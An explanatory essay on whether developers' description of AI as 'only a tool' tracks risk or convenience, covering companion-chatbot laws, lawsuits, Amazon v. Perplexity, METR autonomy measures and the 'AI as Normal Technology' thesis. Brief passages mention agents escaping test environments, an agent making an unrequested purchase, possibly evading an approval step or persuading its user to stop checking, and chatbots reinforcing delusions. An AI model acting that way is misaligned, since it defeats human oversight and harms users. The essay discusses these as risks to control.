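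The British trial comes closer to measuring harm, and found little. After a month, people with the warmer versions had no better or worse emotional or social health than people with the colder ones. There were some signs of dependence. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would come to want the AI more while liking it less. But among participants who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version at the end, 16% felt worse for it, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

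The Replika trial found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships either, and in a follow-up the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). In *Chatbots as social companions* (2023), 82% of companion users described only good effects, although people who had been harmed had probably stopped using the product and so weren't included. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found lower well-being among people who confided more in companion chatbots, possibly because unhappy people have more to confide. It recommends telling users outright that a chatbot is not a person and has no feelings, but it did not test whether this helps.

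All of these trials studied fairly ordinary adults. Delusions and suicide are rare enough that a trial of 1,000 or 2,000 people would probably miss even a large change in the risk. The finding of little average harm therefore provides almost no evidence about the users whom defenders most want to protect.

### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Legislators have not waited for this evidence. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots. According to the California Assembly's summary for its members, an early version would have required a notice to every user at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. The final text, in LegiScan's *CA SB243*, requires the notice every three hours only for users the company knows are minors. The notice must remind them that they should take a break and that the chatbot is "artificially generated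 and not human".

According to a California Senate analysis, the company has to tell other users that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it was human. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law doesn't explain how to apply this test, and suggests that companies disclose anyway because users may be able to sue. New York has had a similar law since November 2025, which requires reminders for users of every age. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes California's law as part of a wider movement among the states.

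These notices correct a mistake that few people at risk make. Someone in a delusional spiral usually knows that the chatbot is a machine, and is thrilled because they believe the machine has become conscious. Telling them it isn't human doesn't contradict that belief. The three-hour interval is also odd, because the heaviest user in the OpenAI and MIT trial averaged under 28 minutes a day and would rarely have seen a notice, though some teenagers no doubt talk to companion apps for much longer.

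Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University think that reminding people they're talking to a chatbot could do harm. They made the argument in a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. Several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots know what they are talking to and become attached anyway. Many confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip, and confiding tends to deepen attachment. A reminder might therefore strengthen the attachment it is meant to weaken. Laestadius added in an interview with WUWM (2026) that it might also encourage people to reveal intimate things without the legal protection they would have with a doctor or lawyer.

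The two researchers are most concerned about isolated people. Laestadius argues that if a chatbot is the only thing that makes someone feel less alone, being told that it isn't human "may backfire by making them feel even more alone". The researchers warn that in extreme cases a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts, and mention a young person whose last message expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its own reality. One such message can't establish that reminders cause the wish. They base their argument on related research, not on a trial of reminders.

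No one seems to have published a trial in which some regular users of a companion app got reminders and others did not, which would settle the disagreement between the two researchers and the legislators. Michigan State University (2026) reports that the researchers want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best. They don't oppose every reminder, and think one may do less harm in a casual conversation than when a user is lonely or upset. Reminders would then be timed by the subject of the conversation instead of by how much time has passed.

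SB 243 has other provisions that could help users equally, whether they believe the chatbot is conscious or think it is only a tool. Companies must have a procedure for responding when a user mentions suicide, refer that user to a crisis line, publish the procedure and report each year how many referrals they made.

### When the company could have foreseen the attachment

Some critics worry less about the tool message failing than about companies using it against the people it is meant to protect. Once a company has told users that its chatbot is only a tool, it can say that anyone who fell in love with it ignored a clear warning. OpenAI made this type of argument in the Raine case when it relied on its terms of use.

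But attachment is a predictable response, and developers know it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI has acknowledged that its chatbot's human-like voice could encourage emotional attachment in some users. Kirk and colleagues compared 100 leading models from 2023 to 2025 and found that they had grown steadily warmer. In warmth, the typical 2025 model was a little over halfway from the neutral version of the team's own chatbot to the moderately warm version, which produced the most attachment.

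Defenders can answer that warning users doesn't have to excuse a company from making its product safer. Suleyman's proposals, for instance, put that duty on designers. Courts in product cases also often hold that a manufacturer can't rely on a warning if it could reasonably have made the product safer. This is a good reply for anyone who wants both the warning and the safer design, but it doesn't help a company that offers the warning instead.

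Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 over how it built and presented ChatGPT. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states argue that OpenAI engineered the chatbot to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it. They say it then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan attacks. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused OpenAI of calling ChatGPT safe even as it harmed people, "all while pretending to be their fake friend". Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states also object to AI agents that can hack.

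Each state sued in its own courts, and seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans. The states are suing under consumer protection law, an approach that has already won $942 million from Meta. OpenAI replied that it has age-specific protections that many competitors lack, including parental controls and reminders to take a break. It also said that no system is perfect, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *'OpenAI is hurting kids'*. No court has ruled on the allegations.

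A claim of this kind depends on what a company told the public and whether it was true, so it matters less whether a particular user behaved sensibly. The tool framing could even become a liability. If Altman calls ChatGPT a tool and the states can prove that the company designed it to act as a friend, they can present the difference as the deception. Idaho, which denies AI personhood, is one of the eight states. Its two positions are reasonably consistent, because a state can insist that a chatbot is a thing and also that its maker sold it as something else.

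### Denials that go beyond the evidence

The other objection is about honesty. Developers have trained chatbots to say that they feel nothing, which is the surest way to spread that message. But if nobody knows whether such systems have experiences, a flat denial is a claim the developer can't support. Users might reasonably wonder whether the chatbot has been trained to make other unsupported claims for their own good.

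Training a model to deny having feelings might also affect its other views and abilities. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) reports that models made to claim consciousness also moved closer to human beliefs and values in general. Its questions covered belief in God and whether the ocean, trees and other people have minds. That would suggest that a model's view of itself is linked to many of its other views. However, *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) concludes that whether a model attributes a mind to itself is separable from its ability to reason about what other people think. If so, developers could discourage a model from claiming feelings without making it worse at understanding the person it is talking to. Neither result shows that a model trained to deny having feelings becomes dishonest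 about other things.

A frightened 14-year-old at two in the morning needs a short, clear answer, as defenders might say, and a chatbot can give one without going beyond the evidence. California's wording, "artificially generated and not human", is true on every theory of consciousness, and so is a statement that a chatbot can't come to the house or take the place of a doctor. *The Rise of AI Companions* recommends that chatbots also disclaim all feelings and experience, but nobody can verify that disclaimer. Training a model not to claim feelings would have removed one of the most worrying features of the delusional chat logs, and a developer can do this without training the model to insist that it has none.

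Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics who co-wrote the study on advice-taking, thinks people could make serious mistakes by wrongly attributing consciousness to AI or by wrongly denying it. In a paper he calls a centrist manifesto, he expects millions of users to believe that chatbots have human-like consciousness when they are only imitating it. He also thinks AI might really become conscious in some form quite unlike ours, and that the science is too immature to rule this out. Persuading the public that conscious AI is absurd would protect people from the first mistake but make the second more likely, while warning that AI may soon be conscious would encourage users to believe that their current chatbots already are.

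Birch's account of the first mistake suggests something more useful to tell users than that they are talking to a tool. A company's computers may process successive messages in different data centres, carrying over only the text of the conversation and any stored notes, even though people feel that a single companion stays with them from one message to the next. A chatbot could explain this to a user who believes it has been waiting for them, and the explanation would be accurate whether or not any AI system is conscious.

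## Testing whether the framing follows risk or convenience

Showing that developers benefit from calling AI only a tool doesn't prove the claim false, but their motive makes their saying it weaker evidence that it is true.

### How much a self-interested claim is worth

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular system is only a tool, meaning that it has no goals of its own. Its developer, with future lawsuits in mind, would call it a tool with probability 0.9 if that were true and 0.8 if it were false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, gives the new probability once the developer has said "tool":

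(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53

The belief moves from 50% to 53%. An engineer with nothing to gain might say "tool" with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.2 if it were false, so her statement would raise the same 50% belief to about 82%.

Agreement among companies is weaker evidence when they share the same motives. If ten developers made the claim independently, each with the probabilities above, the belief would reach about 76%. But companies with similar investors and similar worries about liability will probably make the claim for the same reasons, in which case the tenth statement adds almost nothing to the first.

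Admissions that hurt the speaker deserve more attention. The developer in the example would avoid the word "tool" with probability 0.1 if the system were a tool and 0.2 if it were not. If the developer does avoid the word, the probability that the system is a tool falls from 50% to 33%, a much bigger change than the three-point increase from its endorsement. American courts use similar reasoning. They normally exclude hearsay, but when a speaker is unavailable to testify, they can admit a remark so damaging to that speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it was true.

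The discount applies to plaintiffs, rivals and campaigners as well as developers, but only to a speaker's word, not to reasons that other people can check. Suleyman's account of how memory and a steady personality create an illusion of consciousness would be just as good coming from someone with no AI to sell.

The hardest number to estimate is the 0.8, the chance that a company would say "tool" even if it were untrue. The company's conduct offers some clues. It passes a consistency test if it describes one system the same way to courts, customers, investors and users. It passes a cost test if it keeps the description when that becomes expensive, and a sensitivity test if the description changes as the system becomes more autonomous. A company can fail one of these tests without being dishonest, because its products may differ, its employees may disagree, or people may change their minds.

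### Perplexity's employee

A dispute over online shopping is the clearest example for the consistency test because it involves one company and one product over less than a year. Perplexity, a start-up known for AI search, released a web browser called Comet in 2025. Its optional AI agent, the Assistant, can shop for users. When someone asks it to find a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next. Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive beforehand that it would not allow this. Amazon could have blocked the Assistant if it had identified itself to websites, but Perplexity chose not to have it do so.

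After Comet's release, Amazon sent Perplexity a letter demanding that it stop sending AI agents to buy goods. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025) reports that Perplexity replied in a blog post on 4 November 2025 that Amazon did not believe in "your right to hire labor, to have an assistant or an employee". Amazon sued the same day. Storyboard18 described the dispute as a clash over digital labour, since people had long thought of software as a tool that users own and operate.

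In court, Perplexity went back to describing its agent as software rather than as an employee. Its opening brief on appeal argued that an agent shopping on Amazon acts no differently from a person visiting the site in a browser, according to Mealey's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026). The appeals court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026) quotes the company's description of the Assistant as "mere computer software", with no intent beyond the user's instructions. Perplexity compared it to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout.

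Amazon argued the opposite. It pointed out that Perplexity itself had said the Assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper", and argued that Perplexity was responsible for this autonomous behaviour because its servers directed it. Amazon had commercial reasons to object to the agent, however it was classified. Semafor's *Perplexity cries ‘bully’ over Amazon’s legal threats* (2025) notes that Amazon earned $56 billion in a year from advertisements, which an AI agent has no reason to look at. Amazon also launched its own AI agents in 2025.

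The case depended on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, which Congress wrote in the 1980s. According to a report carried by Stockopedia, Judge John Hinderaker asked at the June 2026 hearing, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" Another judge, Eric Tung, thought much depended on finding the right analogy. Perhaps the user was handing Perplexity a key, and Perplexity was then entering Amazon's computers.

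In March a trial judge ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant off Amazon. The courts put that order on hold during the appeal, and on 4 August the appeals court overturned it. The statute punishes "whoever" gains access to a computer without permission, and Judge Milan Smith reasoned that this means a person. However advanced the Assistant was, he wrote, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, so the court concluded that the user was the one gaining access, with the Assistant's help. It also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* records that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union also urged the court to reject Amazon's reading. Neither group sells a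 shopping agent, so their objection carries more weight than Perplexity's.

The ruling is narrower than the word "tool" might suggest. It concerns what Amazon was likely to prove, and the court expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other kinds of cases, such as an injury claim. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) advises developers that a system whose servers contact a website directly might be treated differently, and asks whether the distinction between tool and person will last as agents become more autonomous.

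Perplexity's two descriptions conflict over whether the Assistant is anything like a person, but both put the user in charge and make Perplexity merely a supplier. An employer is responsible for what an employee does at work, and a person who uses a tool is responsible for how they use it. The change of wording is therefore less of a contradiction than it first appears, and more convenient for Perplexity. That convenience doesn't extend to Perplexity's customers, because Amazon can still restrict shopping agents through the terms its users accept, as the court noted.

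### Automated researchers at OpenAI

OpenAI is harder to judge because it builds several kinds of system. Altman called ChatGPT "clearly a tool" in 2024, and the company's lawyers call it a service. In a 2026 post on X, Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to "augment and elevate" people, not build "entities to replace them" (Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI*). In *Built for broad benefit*, a company plan published on 8 June 2026, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company's bigger task was now to turn AI's capabilities into "tools people can actually use to thrive".

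The first of the three goals in that plan is to build an automated AI researcher. The previous autumn, OpenAI had announced that it wanted a system that could do research entirely on its own by March 2028. In the June plan, OpenAI instead expects that AI may do "a significant fraction of our research" by then, alongside the company's staff. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* points out the change and leaves open whether OpenAI made it for technical or social reasons.

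By September the company had built what it calls a research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports the company's estimate that its agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do. On the day the company announced the intern, Pachocki published *An Alien Mind* (2026) on its site, an essay about AI and the difficulty of keeping it aligned. The essay's first heading is "Intellect we don't fully understand".

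People don't call ordinary tools alien minds or interns, but ChatGPT could be a tool even if a research system inside OpenAI is something more, and an intern who works under direction is still under somebody's control. OpenAI also described both the tools and the automated researcher in the same public document, so it wasn't telling customers one thing and researchers another. The choice of word for each topic does look convenient, though. The June plan uses "tools" for what the public will get and reserves "researcher" for what OpenAI will have.

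Pachocki's title counts against the tool framing, and it came from a senior employee of a company that benefits from that framing. By the reasoning above, it should carry more weight than another statement that ChatGPT is a tool. How much more depends on whether he also had something to gain, since a company raising money may also benefit if people think it has built a mind.

### Suleyman's digital species

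Before he joined Microsoft, Suleyman ran Inflection AI, which made the companion chatbot Pi. Wilkins, in *Top Microsoft AI Boss Concerned AI Will Start to Demand Rights*, recalls that Inflection marketed Pi as "kind" and "supportive", and that Suleyman boasted of its millions of weekly users and "huge retention". At the 2024 TED conference, he said the word "tools" did not capture what AI could do. According to Quartz, he said people should think of AI systems as "a new kind of digital species". He discussed the metaphor again that October, and Microsoft AI's *What is AI anyway?* still promotes the talk for its "unignorable metaphor". In August 2025 he published the essay arguing that companies should build AI for people and not to be a person.

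Mustafa Suleyman's reasons have been more consistent than his metaphors, though a quick reading may suggest that he promoted AI as a companion, then as a species, and then warned everyone else against both. In 2024 he wanted people to think of AI as a species so that they would contain it and keep human agency at its centre, and his 2025 essay has much the same aim. The essay doesn't call AI a tool either, so he hasn't switched sides in the argument.

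He may also have learned something in between. In 2024 he thought the previous two or three years had brought "very, very few downsides" and that it was hard to name a harm a language model had caused. By the time of the essay there were many reports of users who had fallen in love with a chatbot or thought it was divine. If those reports convinced him that it was unwise to call AI a new species, he was responding to evidence. But Microsoft kept promoting the talk, which makes it harder to believe that he had changed his mind.

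### Digital workers and machines that learn

Businesses that sell AI agents to other businesses often describe them as staff. In December 2024 Salesforce, a maker of business software, launched a new version of its agents as a "digital labor" platform. The start-up Artisan put up billboards in San Francisco telling companies to stop hiring humans, though it was still hiring them itself. The language appeals to a buyer who is comparing the price of an agent with a salary. The contract is still for software, and Salesforce at first charged $2 per conversation. A sales slogan is weak evidence of what a company believes, since buyers know that nobody is supplying a worker. But the slogan matters when an agent makes an expensive mistake, because a vendor that promised a worker will have trouble arguing that the customer should have supervised the agent as a tool.

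A company can use both descriptions in the same copyright dispute. In *OpenAI and journalism*, a January 2024 post replying to a lawsuit from The New York Times, OpenAI compared training a model on the world's information to the broad education that people receive. It also suggested that the newspaper had manipulated its prompts to make ChatGPT reproduce articles, and said it expected users to act responsibly. OpenAI later lost the GEMA case in Munich, where it had also blamed users' prompts for ChatGPT's reproduction of song lyrics.

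These claims don't strictly contradict each other, since a model could learn somewhat as a student does and still produce text only when a user asks. But a student who learns a song and sings it at a paid concert is responsible for the performance, even if someone in the audience requested it. Under OpenAI's argument, the model is as free to read as a student, but the user is responsible for what it produces.

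In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco disagreed about whether training a model on books is like teaching a person. They ruled within days of each other on whether companies could train models on authors' books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup likened the authors' complaint to objecting that schoolchildren are taught to write well. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria rejected that comparison because a child who learns from books is nothing like a product that lets one person generate countless competing works. Both judges found the training in their cases lawful, although Alsup did not excuse Anthropic's library of pirated copies. Under American law, the question is what a copy is for and how it affects the market for the original, so developers can defend training without claiming that their models learn as people do. If they make that claim anyway, they have little reason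 to object when others ask what else a model has in common with a student.

### The statements by audience

| Date | Speaker | Audience | Description | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2024 | Inflection | Users | A "kind" and "supportive" companion | Wilkins |
| January 2024 | OpenAI | Public, during a lawsuit | A learner in training; a product that users can misuse | *OpenAI and journalism* |
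| Early 2024 | Altman | Magazine readers | "Clearly a tool" | The Advocate |
| 2024 | Suleyman | TED audience | "A new kind of digital species" | Quartz |
| December 2024 | Salesforce | Business customers | Digital labour | Launch announcement |
| August 2025 | Suleyman | General readers | Something companies should not build to be a person | Wilkins |
| November 2025 | Perplexity | Public | Labour that the user hires | SiliconANGLE |
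| 2026 | Perplexity | Appeals court | Software with no intent of its own | Smith |
| June 2026 | Altman and Pachocki | Public | Tools for people; an automated researcher for OpenAI | Altman and Pachocki |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Public and researchers | A research intern under human direction | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | Pachocki | Public and researchers | An "alien mind" | Pachocki |

Companies tend to describe AI to customers as a worker or companion, and to courts as software. They tell people worried about their jobs that AI will help them. This is roughly what we would expect if companies chose their words to suit the audience. But these examples are well known partly because they look inconsistent, so we can't tell from them how common this is. Among these examples, only Perplexity clearly described the same product differently to the public and to a court.

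### What companies do when the word costs them money

Developers do worse on the test of whether they still call AI a tool when doing so could cost them money. If "tool" means a manufactured thing, the word supports applying strict product liability, and in that context the industry has usually preferred another word. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service, and the trade association NetChoice opposed Missouri's attempt to classify AI systems as products. xAI did call Grok a "neutral tool", but in a lawsuit where that description helped it.

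Design decisions cost a developer more than statements do. A developer that wanted users to see its chatbot as a tool could make it plainer and less affectionate, but would probably lose some users. Kirk and colleagues found that leading models have instead become warmer. There may be good reasons for this, but one would expect the opposite from an industry that badly wanted people to think of its products as tools.

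Anthropic has taken a legal risk by treating Claude's moral status as open, so its refusal to say "only a tool" passes this test better than most uses of the phrase do. No large developer is known to have insisted on the tool framing when doing so hurt its own interests. One may exist, but it would be hard to find because developers seldom publish the features they decided not to build, such as a warmer chatbot.

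### Whether the word keeps up with the machines

The sensitivity test applies to only one meaning of "tool", that people direct what the system does. A system that works alone for a week may feel no more than a calculator does, and a legislature could reasonably treat both as property. Someone who calls AI a tool only to mean that it has no feelings or is property has no reason to change their wording as AI becomes more autonomous.

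METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has the best-known measure of how much a model can do alone. It gives models tasks that people have also attempted, and records how long the people took. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling about every 3.6 months.

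A time horizon measures autonomy only indirectly, since a dishwasher can also run unattended for two hours, but longer tasks do contain more decisions. Suppose an agent makes one choice that matters for every ten minutes of human work it replaces. A one-hour task then contains six such choices, and a 27-hour task contains 162. A user could probably reconstruct six choices from the finished work, but few people would try to reconstruct 162. The claim that the user directed the work is therefore less accurate for the longer task, even though the user gave the same kind of instruction.

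The exact horizons are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

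METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that agents do substantially worse when their work is judged as a whole by people rather than by an automatic check. In the November tests, models designed new evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's chart with figures from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the forecast task lengths were 33 times those that agents were completing at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. On these figures, people at the companies still have to break up the work and check it much more often than the chart implies, which is a point in favour of the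 tool framing.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests agents on complete, real paid freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 when it announced the model in November 2026. Freelance clients usually describe the result they want and leave the method to the freelancer, so a rising score means that agents can do more work on those terms.

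Altman's "clearly a tool" dates from when ChatGPT mostly answered questions. The public part of OpenAI's June 2026 plan and xAI's complaint from July still use the word "tool", though the systems have changed. OpenAI's more technical descriptions have changed too, from an intern it has already built to a researcher it hopes to build. Its September post states that people still set the company's research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. That is more useful than calling the system a tool, because it specifies which decisions people keep. Outsiders could ask next year whether the statement is still true, and OpenAI would have to revise it if it weren't.

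### Which risks the word describes

The word "tool" describes misuse well, because the important facts are what the user wanted and how easily they got it. It also fits many defects. The caterer's agent that bought the peanut sauce is like a saw without a guard, and an engineer can fix it in a similar way.

The tool framing fits even a danger that seems unlike those of ordinary tools. Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, worries that governments with autonomous weapons and automated offices may no longer need the cooperation of soldiers, officials or taxpayers. These machines would be dangerous because, like good tools, they would do whatever their owners wanted, even when a human soldier might refuse.

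The tool framing works badly for system behaviour that nobody wanted. After the Hugging Face incident, Ball wrote on OpenAI's blog, giving his own view and not the company's, that people must also be open to risks that don't originate with malicious humans. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool could still call such behaviour a defect, and that might be enough for a court deciding who should pay, but it isn't enough to prevent the behaviour. The manufacturer of a faulty drill can usually find the broken part and reproduce the failure, but an agent's behaviour may depend on the task, the software it can reach and what other agents are doing, and it may not recur when engineers look for it.

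Safety engineers must ask what an agent might do to finish a task when the permitted methods fail, and what it could reach if it tried. They limit its permissions, log its actions and make sure somebody can stop it. People who consider only the risks from users and broken parts may not see the need for these precautions until after an accident. In 2024 Suleyman expected it to be five to ten years before people had to confront the dangers of autonomous models, but agents were breaking out of test environments within about two years.

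## How the tool framing fits the view of AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also call AI a tool, although they have no AI product to protect. They set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They are turning it into a book, so they have some interest in the idea's success, but none in the outcome of OpenAI's lawsuits. So avoiding liability can't be the only reason people call AI a tool.

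### What "normal" means

Narayanan and Kapoor offer "AI is normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how people should treat it. They class AI with electricity and the internet, and reject the view that it is like a separate species. They predict that AI will transform the economy over decades. They also argue that people should keep control of AI through ordinary institutions, without drastic new government powers.

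In this view, a normal technology can still have large effects. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan compares AI to the industrial revolution and says it is not "just like a hammer or a toothbrush". In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, the pair admit that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title. They kept "normal" to show that they opposed the belief that AI is an exception to everything people have learned from earlier technologies.

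The original essay calls AI a tool "that we can and should remain in control of". This combines a prediction that we can keep control with a prescription that we should, and someone could accept either without the other. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor add that their thesis concerns AI's relationship with society, which they distinguish from the question of whether a particular user does better to think of a system as a tool, an intern or a tutor. Of the meanings of "only a tool", theirs is closest to the design rule, and it doesn't depend on whether AI feels anything or could own property.

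### Why they expect slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI's path from research to economic change into four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. The last stage takes decades. When electricity reached factories, owners at first only replaced the steam engine with an electric generator, which didn't work. They took about 40 years to learn to rearrange factories around power that could go wherever a machine needed it, and to change how they hired and trained workers.

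Narayanan thinks software is following the same path. In the keynote he estimates that coding and debugging made up only about a third of a software engineer's work before AI. The rest was deciding what to build and delivering something the engineer could take responsibility for. Suppose a project takes 90 hours, 30 of them coding, and an AI agent makes the coding ten times faster. The project would then take 63 hours, and it would still take 60 if the coding were instant.

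Unreliability also slows adoption. Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that their accuracy rose dramatically while their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that completes 70% of a firm's tasks might always succeed at the same 70%, and the firm could then safely automate those tasks. If it instead fails at random, the chance of ten successes in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so someone has to check all its work. None of the agent benchmarks the team examined distinguished between these two cases.

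The journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with the pair about AI's dangers, accepted this part of their argument in May 2026. He noted that economic growth was about average, American unemployment was below 5%, and employment was rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's environment. Narayanan's October interview on The Ezra Klein Show, *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), takes its title from this distinction. A visitor from the ancient world would have much the same brain as a modern engineer but could do far less, because the engineer has inherited centuries of learning and tools. Similarly, a very capable AI system can do little until somebody gives it access to money, machines or other software.

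People can therefore limit what a system does without fully understanding how it works, using permissions, logs and cut-offs that safety engineers already rely on. The caterer whose agent bought the peanut sauce could have let it draft orders but approved any substitutions herself. Even a much cleverer agent could not have bought the sauce then, unless it found a way around the approval step or persuaded her to stop checking.

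In the September guide, the pair argue that people can control AI in this way without first aligning its aims with their own, and add that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". This claim is much stronger than the one about slow adoption, and they accept that a reader can believe either without the other.

### Where they disagree with the companies

Companies that plead misuse hold the user responsible, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor give developers and deployers the main responsibility for preventing accidents and want safety regulation wherever market incentives fall short. They are closer to the industry on deliberate misuse. In *At a glance*, a list of their essays, they sum up one from March 2024 by comparing an AI model that nobody can misuse to a computer that nobody can use for bad things. Perault later used almost the same comparison. But Narayanan and Kapoor are arguing about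 which defences work. A model that writes a polite email can't detect whether the sender is a fraudster, whereas a bank may notice the fraudulent payment. Their argument doesn't settle who should pay when a developer could cheaply have prevented the harm.

The pair set out their views on regulation most fully in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their May 2026 reply to Thompson. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for them, or bypasses normal government through emergency powers. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. Requiring licences to release AI models would have at least the first two.

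"AI as Normal Technology" also questions whether restrictions on who can build powerful AI would last. Controls on nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium being hard to get, but the techniques for building AI are widely known, and freely available models are only months behind the best. The paper favors resilience instead, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. For example, laboratories could screen orders for synthetic DNA, which would help against attackers whether or not they had used AI. Hospitals, schools and power grid operators could use AI to find weaknesses in their own software before criminals did.

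Developers would not welcome some of this. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency and audit requirements, and they want legal "safe harbours" for safety research, which would stop companies from using their terms of service against outsiders who test their models for flaws. They also want governments to make reducing uncertainty about AI a major policy goal, and companies hold much of the evidence needed for that. A legal scholar points out in a Jotwell review that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against drastic measures doesn't extend to laws on harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes and misinformation. Citing it against a law on discriminatory hiring software would be a misuse.

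The advice in "AI as Normal Technology" that suits developers best is to pursue resilience, which the paper says "does not impose costs on AI companies". If those companies don't pay to protect hospitals and power grids, taxpayers and the hospitals themselves will have to. The paper says that restrictions on AI companies are "morally satisfying" because they burden those who create the risks. It doesn't explain why the same companies shouldn't help pay for resilience, though nothing in its thesis rules that out. Cars are a normal technology, and their manufacturers pay for the injuries that defective cars cause.

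Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with developers more openly about hype. Narayanan said in his keynote that when they looked into layoffs blamed on AI, every company involved was under financial pressure and had found AI a convenient excuse. He thinks companies want people to use agents as black boxes, and calls this a trap in which people would gradually lose control. Developers and officials often argue against regulation by saying that the first country to reach some milestone in AI will get the economic rewards. Narayanan rejects this because most of the work of using AI well happens afterwards and elsewhere.

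### OpenAI's two schools of thought

In its 6 November 2025 post asking for minimal extra regulation of today's AI, OpenAI contrasts the "normal technology" school of thought with a second one. The first school holds that society will have time to adapt, so conventional public policy should work. In that case, OpenAI recommends promoting innovation, protecting the privacy of conversations with AI, and working with the federal government to prevent misuse.

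The call for minimal regulation doesn't follow from the premise. If conventional policy works, legislators have a reason to use it, and conventional policy on electricity came to include wiring codes and inspections. OpenAI praises building codes and fire standards in the same post, but as a model for safety principles that the leading laboratories would agree on among themselves. Its priorities for the first case include misuse but not accidents caused by a model's design. Narayanan and Kapoor hold developers largely responsible for those accidents.

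The second school expects superintelligence to arrive faster than society can adapt. OpenAI concludes that typical regulation could not do much in that case either, and that the company would probably need to work closely with the executive branches of several governments. So ordinary legislation has only a small role whichever school is right, since it is hardly needed if AI is normal. OpenAI does make accountability to public institutions the most important principle, though it leaves open how to achieve this. It also supports regular reporting by laboratories and a "resilience ecosystem" like the one that grew up around cybersecurity, and Narayanan and Kapoor want much the same.

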